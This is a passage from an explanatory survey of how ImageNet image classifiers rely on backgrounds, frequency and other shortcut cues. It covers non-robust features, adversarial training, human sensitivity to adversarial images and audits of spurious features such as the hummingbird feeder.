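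Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the surviving pixels clustered along the borders, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But when they tried the faster method on CIFAR-10, it also kept many border pixels, while the slower method had mostly kept pixels elsewhere. A picture has many subsets of pixels that are sufficient for the classification, and the search method affects which one is found. The network may still have used the lamp when classifying the whole photograph, even if a patch of sky is enough for it to output "traffic light".

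### Keeping only some frequencies

Every picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns that differ in direction and fineness. Coarse waves, or low frequencies, carry the broad areas of light and dark, and fine ones carry edges and small details. Removing some of these waves can remove most of a picture's information without removing any pixels. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class.

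Their program divides the frequencies into blocks and tries many random selections of 60% of the blocks. For each class, it keeps the selections on which the network does best, divides them into smaller blocks and repeats the process. After six rounds, 0.6⁶ ≈ 5% of the frequencies remain. The researchers then filtered the class's test pictures to keep only these frequencies and counted how many the network still recognised. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes passed at different levels. ViT-B is a transformer, and CCT is a transformer that starts with convolutional layers.

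| Share of the class's pictures recognised | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 343 | 421 | 520 | 781 |
| More than 50% | 22 | 33 | 54 | 142 |
| More than 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues say these classes are subject to frequency shortcuts. The number of such classes depends almost entirely on the threshold chosen, and for most classes 5% of the frequencies was not enough to recognise half the pictures.

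The only class that passed the highest level for ResNet18 was "window screen". The network recognised 66% of the ordinary pictures of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones. The filter itself may have caused this increase, because keeping only a few frequencies tends to cover a picture with regular stripes, which look like a mesh. The measure counts only how often the network labels pictures of window screens correctly. If the network also labels filtered pictures of dogs "window screen", the frequencies are not a signal for the class.

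The effect of these patterns depended on the test. Networks did better on the affected classes than on the others when tested on new photographs or images with noise and blur, but worse on paintings, toys and other depictions. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most of the patterns correspond to texture, which artworks often lack. A network with a strong frequency pattern can still learn other features. CCT had the most affected classes and about the same ImageNet accuracy as ResNet50, but it scored 57.7% on damaged photographs, compared with 48.9% for ResNet50.

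### Cropping pictures to the object

Researchers can also remove the object's surroundings. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* did this by cropping the validation pictures, using the boxes drawn around objects for ReImageNet, the corrected labels of 2026. The tight crops cover 33% of the original picture on average. The expanded crops extend each box in every direction until it meets another box, so each crop contains one annotated object and covers 82% of the picture on average. The table gives accuracy in percent, measured against the new labels, with the change from whole pictures in brackets.

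| | Whole picture | Largest object's crop | All tight crops | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4 | 80.6 (−10.8) | 58.0 (−33.5) | 77.8 (−13.6) |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.5 | 79.5 (−11.0) | 59.1 (−31.4) | 77.3 (−13.3) |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 89.0 | 82.2 (−6.8) | 71.4 (−17.6) | 78.9 (−10.1) |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4 | 69.8 (−5.6) | 59.7 (−15.7) | 65.8 (−9.6) |

EVA-02 does so much worse on tight crops that it falls behind Gemma 4. The paper attributes this drop to the missing scene context, but cropping changes several other things too. The 96,051 tight crops include many small objects from the corners of photographs, and these objects become blurred when they are enlarged to the network's input size. The paper also notes that models trained on ImageNet's whole pictures have had no training on small, tightly cropped objects.

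Scoring is also stricter on the crops. If a photograph shows a desk, a mouse and a keyboard, a model is right on the whole picture if it names any one of them, but on the crops it has to name all three, one at a time. When a picture has only one box, the expanded crop is the whole picture, so the score doesn't change. The entire loss of 13.6 points on expanded crops must therefore come from pictures with several boxes, where the model has to name objects it could previously skip.

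Testing only the crop of the largest object avoids most of the tiny objects. On these crops, EVA-02 loses 10.8 points and Gemma 4 loses 5.6, which is probably a better guide to how the two differ in their reliance on surroundings than their losses on all crops, 33.5 and 15.7 points. On expanded crops, the two models lose nearly the same share of their original accuracy, 15% for EVA-02 and 13% for Gemma 4.

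### People use context too

The annotators who drew the boxes also needed context. Some objects they had initially labelled, such as a minivan far below a balloon, were only a few dozen pixels wide, and nobody could have recognised them in a crop. In two other pictures, a white cream covers someone's skin. The annotators called it sunscreen on a woman at the beach and body paint on a person at what looks like a festival, but they admit that either name could fit either picture. A classifier that uses the beach to identify sunscreen is relying on the same context as the annotators.

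How much the background should count depends on how clear the object is. If the background and the object are independent clues, their odds multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that an underwater scene makes "fish" 50 times as likely as "dog". If a sharp view of the animal makes "dog" 1,000 times as likely as "fish", the combined odds are 1,000 / 50 = 20 to 1 for a dog. If the animal is a blur that favours "dog" by only 5 to 1, the combined odds are 50 / 5 = 10 to 1 for a fish. An observer who weighs the clues this way relies heavily on the background when the object is blurred but rarely lets it overrule a clear object.

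Models lose accuracy when the background is swapped, even though the whole object is still visible, which suggests that they give the background too much weight. Xiao and colleagues argue that models rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the object itself in most ImageNet pictures. That is plausible, but neither they nor Bersch and colleagues showed their pasted pictures to people. People would probably make more errors on these pictures too, especially when the object is small or is an animal of a breed they barely know.

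Whether a background remains a useful clue in new photographs also depends on why it appears with the class. People put on sunscreen at the beach, so the beach remains a good clue in photographs from any source. Fingers appear with a tench only because anglers photograph their catch. An underwater photograph of the fish would not show fingers, so a classifier that relied on them would lack its clue.

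## Training experiments with signals people cannot see

Anyone can see the angler's fingers around a tench once someone points them out, but other patterns that help to predict a label may be too faint for people to notice. If photographs contain many of these faint patterns, a classifier could combine them to outscore people, even if it recognised the object itself no better.

### Ten thousand faint cues

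Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a simple task in which this happens. Each example belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. One cue is easy to see and points to the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other, fainter cues is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so it is only slightly more likely to point to the right class than the wrong one.

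Suppose there are 10,000 faint cues and η is 0.03. Averaging them keeps the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a number below z, the chances of pointing to the right class are

one faint cue: Φ(0.03 / 1) ≈ 51.2%

the average of all 10,000: Φ(0.03 / 0.01) = Φ(3) ≈ 99.9%

A person who sees only the visible cue gets 95% of the examples right, while a classifier that averages the faint cues gets 99.9% right. The best possible classifier would use both kinds of cue, but the visible one would rarely change its answer, because it favours a class by only 19 to 1, while the faint cues typically favour the true class by about 66 million to 1.

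Now suppose someone shifts every faint cue by 0.06 against the true class. The shift is tiny compared with the random variation in each cue, but it moves the average to three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. The classifier that averages the faint cues is then right about 0.1% of the time, while the person still scores 95%.

Every other classifier faces the same trade-off in the invented task. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ gets at most 19δ of the examples right after the shift, which is 19% for a classifier that is normally 99% accurate. The 99% accurate classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of the 5% of examples whose visible cue misleads. The shift makes the other 95% look just like those examples, because the faint cues now contradict the visible one. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of them right, and 0.95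 × 0.2 = 19%. A classifier trained to withstand the shift has to rely on the visible cue and scores 95%, so it no longer beats the person.

The same paper suggests that classifiers may outscore people on some benchmarks because they rely on brittle features that people do not respond to. The invented task shows only that this is possible, so experiments are needed to test whether real photographs contain such features.

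### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed definitions for such experiments. They wanted to explain adversarial examples, which are pictures altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They argued that the alterations often change real information about the class, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the networks.

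They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0.
- It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change δ to each picture: E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0.
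- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and not the second.

Applied to the invented task, with shifts of up to 0.06 permitted, the definitions give these values.

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness after the worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cue | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One faint cue | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of 10,000 faint cues | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is more useful than the visible cue, but if someone alters it, it indicates the wrong class just as strongly. Ordinary training does not favor the visible cue, because it rewards only correct answers on unaltered pictures. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes the researchers permit, and they usually permit changes that people would ignore.

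### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain useful non-robust features by building training sets in which, as far as possible, only those features predicted the label.

1. They trained an ordinary network on ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list.
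3. They altered the photograph slightly to make the network give the target class. On CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures in ten classes, the total change was at most 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture, that is about 2 of the 255 levels of each colour value.
4. They replaced the photograph's label with the target class. A picture that still looked like a cat might now have the label "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels.
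6. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad groups, such as dog, bird and fish. The table shows percentage accuracy on the ordinary test photographs.

| New network trained on | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, random target classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
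| Altered photographs, next class on the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Almost every label in the altered sets looks wrong to a person, yet the new networks classified ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly much more often than the 10% expected from guessing. They must have learned patterns in the slight alterations that also occur in unaltered photographs.

The last row is especially informative because the visible content predicts the training labels perfectly. A network that learned to label anything that looks like a cat as a deer would do very well in training but get ordinary photographs wrong. After this training, the visible content of an ordinary photograph points to one class and the faint signals to another, much as in a cue-conflict image. The CIFAR-10 network chose the correct class, which the faint signals indicated, 43.7% of the time and the class it had learned to associate with the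 visible content 16.2% of the time. But the alterations had made the faint signals stronger than they are in natural photographs, so these figures don't show how much weight an ordinary network gives those signals.

As a control, the researchers made the alterations with a network they had trained to resist small changes. With the fixed rule, the new CIFAR-10 network then gave the right class 5.8% of the time and the class taught by the visible content 65.5% of the time. Slight changes therefore teach a new network the right classes only if they carry signals that an ordinary network responds to.

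These signals also carried over to new photographs. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes, the networks trained on altered pictures scored 55% with random targets and 44% with the fixed rule. So the signals are not specific to the original test pictures, though they could still come from a collection method that both sets share.

The ImageNet result is harder to interpret. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes that form the nine groups. If the test pictures are spread evenly over those classes, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, not far below 64.4%. Dog was not the most common label in the altered training sets, so there is no obvious reason the new networks would answer that way, but the imbalance makes it unclear how impressive the scores are. The restricted version also puts every dog breed into one group, so it cannot show whether faint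 signals help a network tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, the kind of distinction on which classifiers have outscored people.

### Replies to the experiment

Gabriel Goh objected in a published reply that the alterations might slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and that a new network could learn from this leakage. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Goh found that leakage could produce a small amount of accuracy when the target classes were random. This fits the control, in which even pictures altered with the robust network gave 25.2% accuracy with random targets. Leakage cannot explain the result with the fixed rule, because there the visible content points to the wrong answer.

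In a second reply, Goh noted that under these definitions, adding a useless non-robust feature to a useful robust one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its non-robust part carries no information. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this point but answered that networks trained on such features would not have succeeded on ordinary photographs.

Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful signal. He constructed alterations that fool one network but not others, and networks trained on the altered pictures did not learn to classify ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues agree that some adversarial examples carry useful signals and others do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of network weights. A network's errors on slightly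 altered pictures therefore do not by themselves show that it uses faint signals that predict the label, because training may have left it with blind spots that do not improve its accuracy.

There is evidence that different networks use some of the same useful signals. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by other alterations made for ResNet-50, as one would expect if they responded to the same signals.

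*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of these signals are tied to features that people understand. A network might respond to a small but highly predictive part of an animal, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, in such a way that a slight change to the picture can mislead it. Other signals, such as the traces a camera leaves in its pictures, could have nothing to do with the object. Both kinds would count as non-robust, but only the second is clearly spurious. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the signals are less useful than natural features outside the original task. If they were as useful, networks should be able to learn good general representations of pictures from them alone.

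### How much accuracy robust training costs

The invented task suggests that we can measure how much classifiers depend on such signals by training them not to use the signals and seeing how much accuracy they lose. Researchers do this with adversarial training. For each batch of training photographs, the program searches for small changes that increase the network's errors as much as possible, then adjusts the network to classify the changed pictures correctly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L(x, y), which grows as the network's answer for photograph x, with correct label y, gets worse. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of max_δ L(x + δ, y), where δ is the small change to the photograph. Like training on repainted photographs, this makes one kind of cue unreliable without changing the network's design.

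Ilyas and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 and also used ordinary training on two special sets of pictures. They made each picture by altering an unrelated photograph until a network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the photograph they wanted to represent. If the network was robust, the new picture should contain mainly robust features. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last two columns give accuracy when an attacker could change each picture by up to 0.25 or 0.5 in total.

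| Training | Ordinary pictures | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, on a robust network's features | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, on an ordinary network's features | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.4 points. The third row shows that a network can become fairly robust without adversarial training if its training pictures contain few non-robust features, so the fragility of ordinary networks comes partly from their training data.

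In 2019, the same researchers avoided the full ImageNet because robust networks were so hard to train on it. Robust training on ImageNet has since improved a lot. *EasyRobust* (2025) reports adversarially trained networks with top-1 accuracy on unattacked images ranging from 49.1% for VGG13, an old design, to 75.1% for Swin-B, a newer transformer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust networks on 1,000 validation images, using an attack that could change each colour value by at most 4 of 255 levels. It reports the following figures.

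| Robust network | Top-1 on ordinary pictures (%) | Top-1 under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 |

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) lists an ordinary network similar in design to ResNet-101 at 77%, 6 points above the robust one. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in other details of design and training, and a sample of 1,000 images adds a margin of almost 3 points either way.

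The robust networks are probably still less accurate than trained people. Their top-1 scores are close to an ordinary ResNet-50's, which did worse than all five people in the test by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues. But this doesn't show that ordinary classifiers beat people because they use signals people can't see, since adversarial training changes more than how much a network uses those signals.

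### Why the loss is not a clean measure

Adversarial training can make a network less sensitive to legitimate differences between classes. Two breeds of terrier may differ only in small details, so a network that separates them must react strongly to those details, and a slight alteration to a picture can then change the predicted breed. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) makes this point after comparing 18 ImageNet models. Smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate models. By one of the paper's fitted curves, raising top-1 accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the maximum per-pixel change needed to fool a model. Robust networks may therefore lose some accuracy because they are less able to recognise breeds by the details a dog show judge would use.

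The loss in accuracy also depends on how well the training works. All four networks in the table learned to resist changes of the same size, but ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L scored 7.8 and 8.7 points higher than ResNet-101 on ordinary pictures. The faint signals in ImageNet's photographs are the same for all four, so the difference must come from the networks and their training, and further progress could shrink the loss again. With very little training data, adversarial training can even raise accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on handwritten digits, where the altered pictures served as useful extra examples.

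A small loss of accuracy would not prove that ordinary networks ignore faint signals, either. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task with two features in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training still produces a fragile classifier, because nothing in it discourages using the second feature. Adversarial training removes the dependence on that feature without reducing accuracy.

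Adversarial training works only against signals that a small change can reverse. Changing each colour value by 4 levels cannot turn a pasture into a beach, so a robust network may still use grass to recognise cows. It might even rely on grass more than an ordinary network does, if adversarial training has removed other cues.

### Do robust networks see as people do?

Some evidence suggests that robust networks use features closer to the ones people use. Tsipras and colleagues mapped which pixels would most affect a network's answer if changed. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the edges of objects and other visible features for robust ones. When the researchers altered images more heavily to fool a robust network, the images often began to look like the wrong class to people too.

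Reznik and colleagues tested the similarity more directly by making pictures that one robust network confidently assigned to one class and a second network to another. They searched for these pictures using BigGAN, a program that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. They made 1,008 pictures using eight classes, such as lion, golden retriever and race car. Each picture was shown to ten of the 60 participants, who chose between the two classes.

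The four networks agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make the networks disagree with each other, where guessing gives 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' combined average had to be 50%, because the two networks compared on each picture always disagreed, so exactly one matched each human answer. The experiment could only show whether one network was much closer to people than the others, and none was.

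The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks that best resisted attacks were not detectably more human-like. So removing faint, reversible signals does not make a network classify as people do, at least on strange pictures like these. The study reports no comparison with ordinary networks on the same pictures, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brought the robust networks any closer to people.

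### Why training settles on easy cues

In the faint-cue task, a classifier uses the faint cues because they give more right answers. In other tasks, ordinary training can favour a shortcut that is less accurate than the intended rule because the network learns the shortcut sooner.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small two-layer network on such a task. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The right answer is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither entry predicts the answer by itself. The third entry, the shortcut, equals the right answer in most training examples.

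The network learns the third entry first, exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly and with growing confidence. This leaves little error to learn from, so it barely learns the real rule. The proof covers an extreme case in which exceptions to the shortcut become rarer as the lists get longer. In that case, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. If a fixed share of the examples are exceptions, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule too, without forgetting the shortcut.

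With the usual loss for training classifiers, a network learns less from an example the more confident it already is in the right answer. If it gives the right class a probability p, the training signal that raises that class's score is proportional to 1 − p, so the signal is fifty times as strong at 50% confidence as at 99%. Once a shortcut has brought most examples to 99%, they contribute little to learning a better rule.

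A network that relies on this kind of shortcut cannot outscore people who apply the real rule without mistakes.

### Classifiers that model the whole picture

If the problem is that training stops once an easy cue is enough, a different training task might help. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained networks to model what pictures of each class look like. An ordinary classifier estimates P(class | picture) directly. A generative classifier estimates P(picture | class) and combines it with how common each class is:

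P(class | picture) ∝ P(picture | class) · P(class).

For pictures, the researchers used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, the program adds random noise to it and has the model predict that noise once for each possible class. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the class with the smallest average error. The model has to account for the bird as well as the water behind it, so learning only about the water is not enough.

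The table shows the percent accuracy of classifiers trained with this method and with ordinary training on four image datasets and one dataset of written comments. The shifted tests measure accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst, on data from a new source, or both.

| | Ordinary test: standard | Ordinary test: generative | Shifted test: standard | Shifted test: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
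| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite pictures) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifted tests. In CelebA, for example, few blond people are men, so a standard classifier can use gender as a cue for hair colour and then fail on blond men. On the ordinary tests, the generative classifiers did better on three datasets and worse on two. Relying less on shortcuts therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, although it reduced accuracy on the comments by almost 11 points.

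The generative and standard classifiers had different network designs, so the training task may not account for the whole difference. None of the five datasets is ImageNet, but the paper cites earlier work in which diffusion models were competitive with standard classifiers on ImageNet and did better on a set of difficult photographs than their ordinary accuracy would predict. It also notes that resistance to adversarial changes has not carried over to other distribution shifts. A classifier that ignores faint signals can still fail on images from a new hospital, which is another reason not to treat non-robust features and shortcuts as the same thing.

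### Are people blind to these signals?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether alterations designed to fool networks also affect people. They used photographs from three pairs of ImageNet classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they searched for an alteration that would make ten networks choose the other class in the pair. The networks first blurred each picture roughly as the human eye does, so the alterations could not depend on details that people cannot see.

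Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by bursts of visual noise, and chose between the two classes. The researchers compared altered pictures with the originals and with a control in which they turned the alteration upside down before adding it. This control disturbs the picture by the same amount but hardly fools networks. Most people took the test with more than one pair of classes, giving 91 results. Accuracy was lower on the altered pictures than on the originals in 69 of these, and lower than on the upside-down control in 61.

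In another part of the experiment, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. For all three pairs, they chose the class the alteration aimed at significantly more often than chance. People could therefore pick up some information about the target class from the alterations.

But these alterations were visible. They changed colour values by 32 levels out of 255, or 40 when there was no right answer, compared with the 4 levels that the robust ImageNet networks were trained to resist. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that some of them disrupted the edges of objects or changed textures. People with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), a follow-up by Veerabadran and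 colleagues, reports that subtler changes influence people too.

The researchers also removed pictures with large green lawns from the cat and dog test. Almost all of these pictures showed dogs, so both people and networks could have used the lawn as a shortcut.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can predict a network's strange labels when they have time to look. Many of their pictures were patterns that resemble no particular object but that a network labels confidently, such as a golden blob it calls a bagel. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 patterns, each with the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time. In a later experiment with all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

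Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the 88% is the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which gives a different impression from the average share of matching answers. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing at random will match the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. The method also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By that standard, 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing with the network even if everyone had guessed at random.

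| Experiment by Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2 | 50 |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6 | 50 |
| Patterns, all 48 labels | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Pictures like television static, 8 choices | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 choices | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a small altered area | 73.5 | 50 |
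| Altered three-dimensional objects | 59.6 | 50 |

The agreement is above chance throughout, but much of it may come from educated guesses. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the patterns, each with four labels to choose from. When the alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. This fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when the alternatives shared an obvious feature of the pattern. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network was more than 99% confident with all 1,000 classes available, so it was using something that people either could not see or did not connect with volcanoes.

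These patterns are a poor guide to the faint signals in ordinary photographs, because researchers made them to produce extreme responses in networks. The experiments with altered photographs are more relevant, and they suggest that people are at least slightly sensitive to what networks pick up. But a signal that sways a hurried choice between cat and dog may be far too weak to help anyone name one of 1,000 classes. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on wrongly labelled pictures could classify ordinary photographs, but none of these experiments asked people to learn from such pictures.

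## Searches for shortcuts inside trained classifiers

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on texture, backgrounds or faint patterns because they already suspect those cues. In an audit, researchers search a trained classifier for cues that few people would suspect, such as a bird feeder that the classifier takes for a hummingbird. They find what raises the score of a class, show people examples of it, and ask whether it belongs to the object. If it doesn't, they can look for photographs that contain the cue without the object and check how the classifier labels them.

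### Heat maps

Many audits use heat maps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised boats by water, trains by rails and horses by a copyright watermark. The pictures came from PASCAL VOC, a collection gathered automatically from Flickr, and many of its horse photographs had a watermark. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) credits the discovery to Lapuschkin and colleagues and reports that a newly trained VGG16 also relied on a watermark.

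A heat map explains only one answer, so someone might have to look through thousands to find a rare cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group similar heat maps within a class, so that people need to inspect only a few from each group. A group of maps that all highlight the same corner suggests a watermark. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the search to ImageNet, but it analyzed only a few spurious features in 100 classes, as Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues note in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023).

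Heat maps can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, and some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. Such maps can't show what the network learned. Even an accurate map shows only where in the image the evidence is. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi describe a map that highlights a cougar behind wires. The network was responding to the wires, but this became clear only when they altered the image to strengthen the response.

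### Which neurons raise a class score

The larger audits of ImageNet start from a network's last layer. A ResNet-50 describes each picture x with 2,048 numbers φ_j(x), one from each neuron in the layer before the class scores. The score of class k is

score_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k,

where w_kj is a learned weight and b_k a constant. The product w_kj φ_j(x) is therefore what neuron j contributes to the score. The auditors used networks with adversarial training because altering a picture to make one of their neurons respond more strongly tends to bring out something people can recognise, such as wires.

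Singla and Feizi examined 232 classes, including those on which several networks were most and least accurate. For each class, they took the five neurons with the highest average contribution. Online workers saw the five pictures each neuron responded to most, with heat maps and altered versions, and judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each neuron, and the majority called 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious for their class. They came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were judged spurious.

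To test whether ordinary networks use the same features, they added noise to the part of each picture that a neuron responded to. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a part of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all the classes tested, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

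These losses overstate how much the features matter on ordinary photographs. Singla and Feizi tested each feature on the 65 training pictures of the class (about 5%) to which the neuron responded most strongly. A drop of 41.5 points on the drake pictures with the most prominent water doesn't mean the network needs water to recognise most drakes.

Researchers at the University of Maryland later extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and built a test set from the 15 classes for which workers had called all five neurons spurious. They had people outline each object so that it could be covered precisely. When the researchers covered the box around each object with grey, a Swin transformer still named 60% of the objects correctly, down from 81%. On a comparison set of more ordinary classes, its accuracy fell from 87% to 25%. With the boxes covered, VGG16 named 41% of the objects correctly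 in the first set and 3% in the second. Both models therefore relied on surroundings much more for some classes than for others, and an average over all of ImageNet hides the worst cases.

Some of the labels are debatable, including those for "patio" and "dog sled", two of the 15 classes. The "patio" neurons responded to windows, house fronts, furniture and patio chairs, and the "dog sled" neurons responded to trees and dogs. Dogs are not part of a sled, but without them a dog sled is hard to tell from any other sled.

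### The hummingbird and the feeder

Neuhaus and colleagues examined combinations of neurons and used a stricter test of what counts as spurious.

1. For each training picture of a class, they recorded the contributions of all 2,048 neurons to the class score.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the combinations of neurons whose contributions vary most from one picture to the next. The class score is then a constant plus the sum of what these combinations, or components, contribute.
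3. For each of the 128 components that varied most, a program started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase the component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class.
4. A machine learning researcher looked at each image together with the five training pictures in which the component was strongest. A component counted as spurious if the image mainly showed something other than the object, the five pictures consistently contained that thing, and their heat maps mostly highlighted it.

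The labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the 337 components marked as spurious, after which 322 remained across 230 classes. The table compares this audit with Salient ImageNet.

| | Salient ImageNet (2021) | Salient ImageNet, extended | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes examined | 232 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Candidates per class | 5 neurons | 5 neurons | 10 components |
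| Spurious features found | 160 | 630 | 322 |
| Classes with at least one | 93 | 357 | 230 |

The extended Salient ImageNet found almost twice as many features as Neuhaus and colleagues because it counted anything outside the object. They looked only for harmful features, which can trigger the class even when the object is absent. But Salient ImageNet missed some harmful features. Its top five neurons for "hummingbird" all responded to similar pictures, while the second component in Neuhaus and colleagues' analysis responded to bird feeders. A feeder is clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

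To confirm that a feature is harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs of the Open Images collection for ones that contained the feature but not the object. They ranked the photographs by the component's contribution and looked for those that four networks all assigned to the class. The number found ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car", where the spurious feature was graffiti. Many of the "hummingbird" pictures showed red flowers, so the researchers added pictures of feeders from Flickr. All four networks labelled some pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

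These pictures show that a feeder can be enough for a network to label a picture "hummingbird". They don't show how often this happens, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected pictures that fooled the networks. They also don't show that the networks need a feeder to recognise the bird.

Mislabeling feeders as hummingbirds hardly affects a network's ordinary test score, since ImageNet has few pictures of feeders without the bird. Other features do cause errors on the test. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains but are more common in the fireboat pictures, so networks mislabel some fountains as fireboats.

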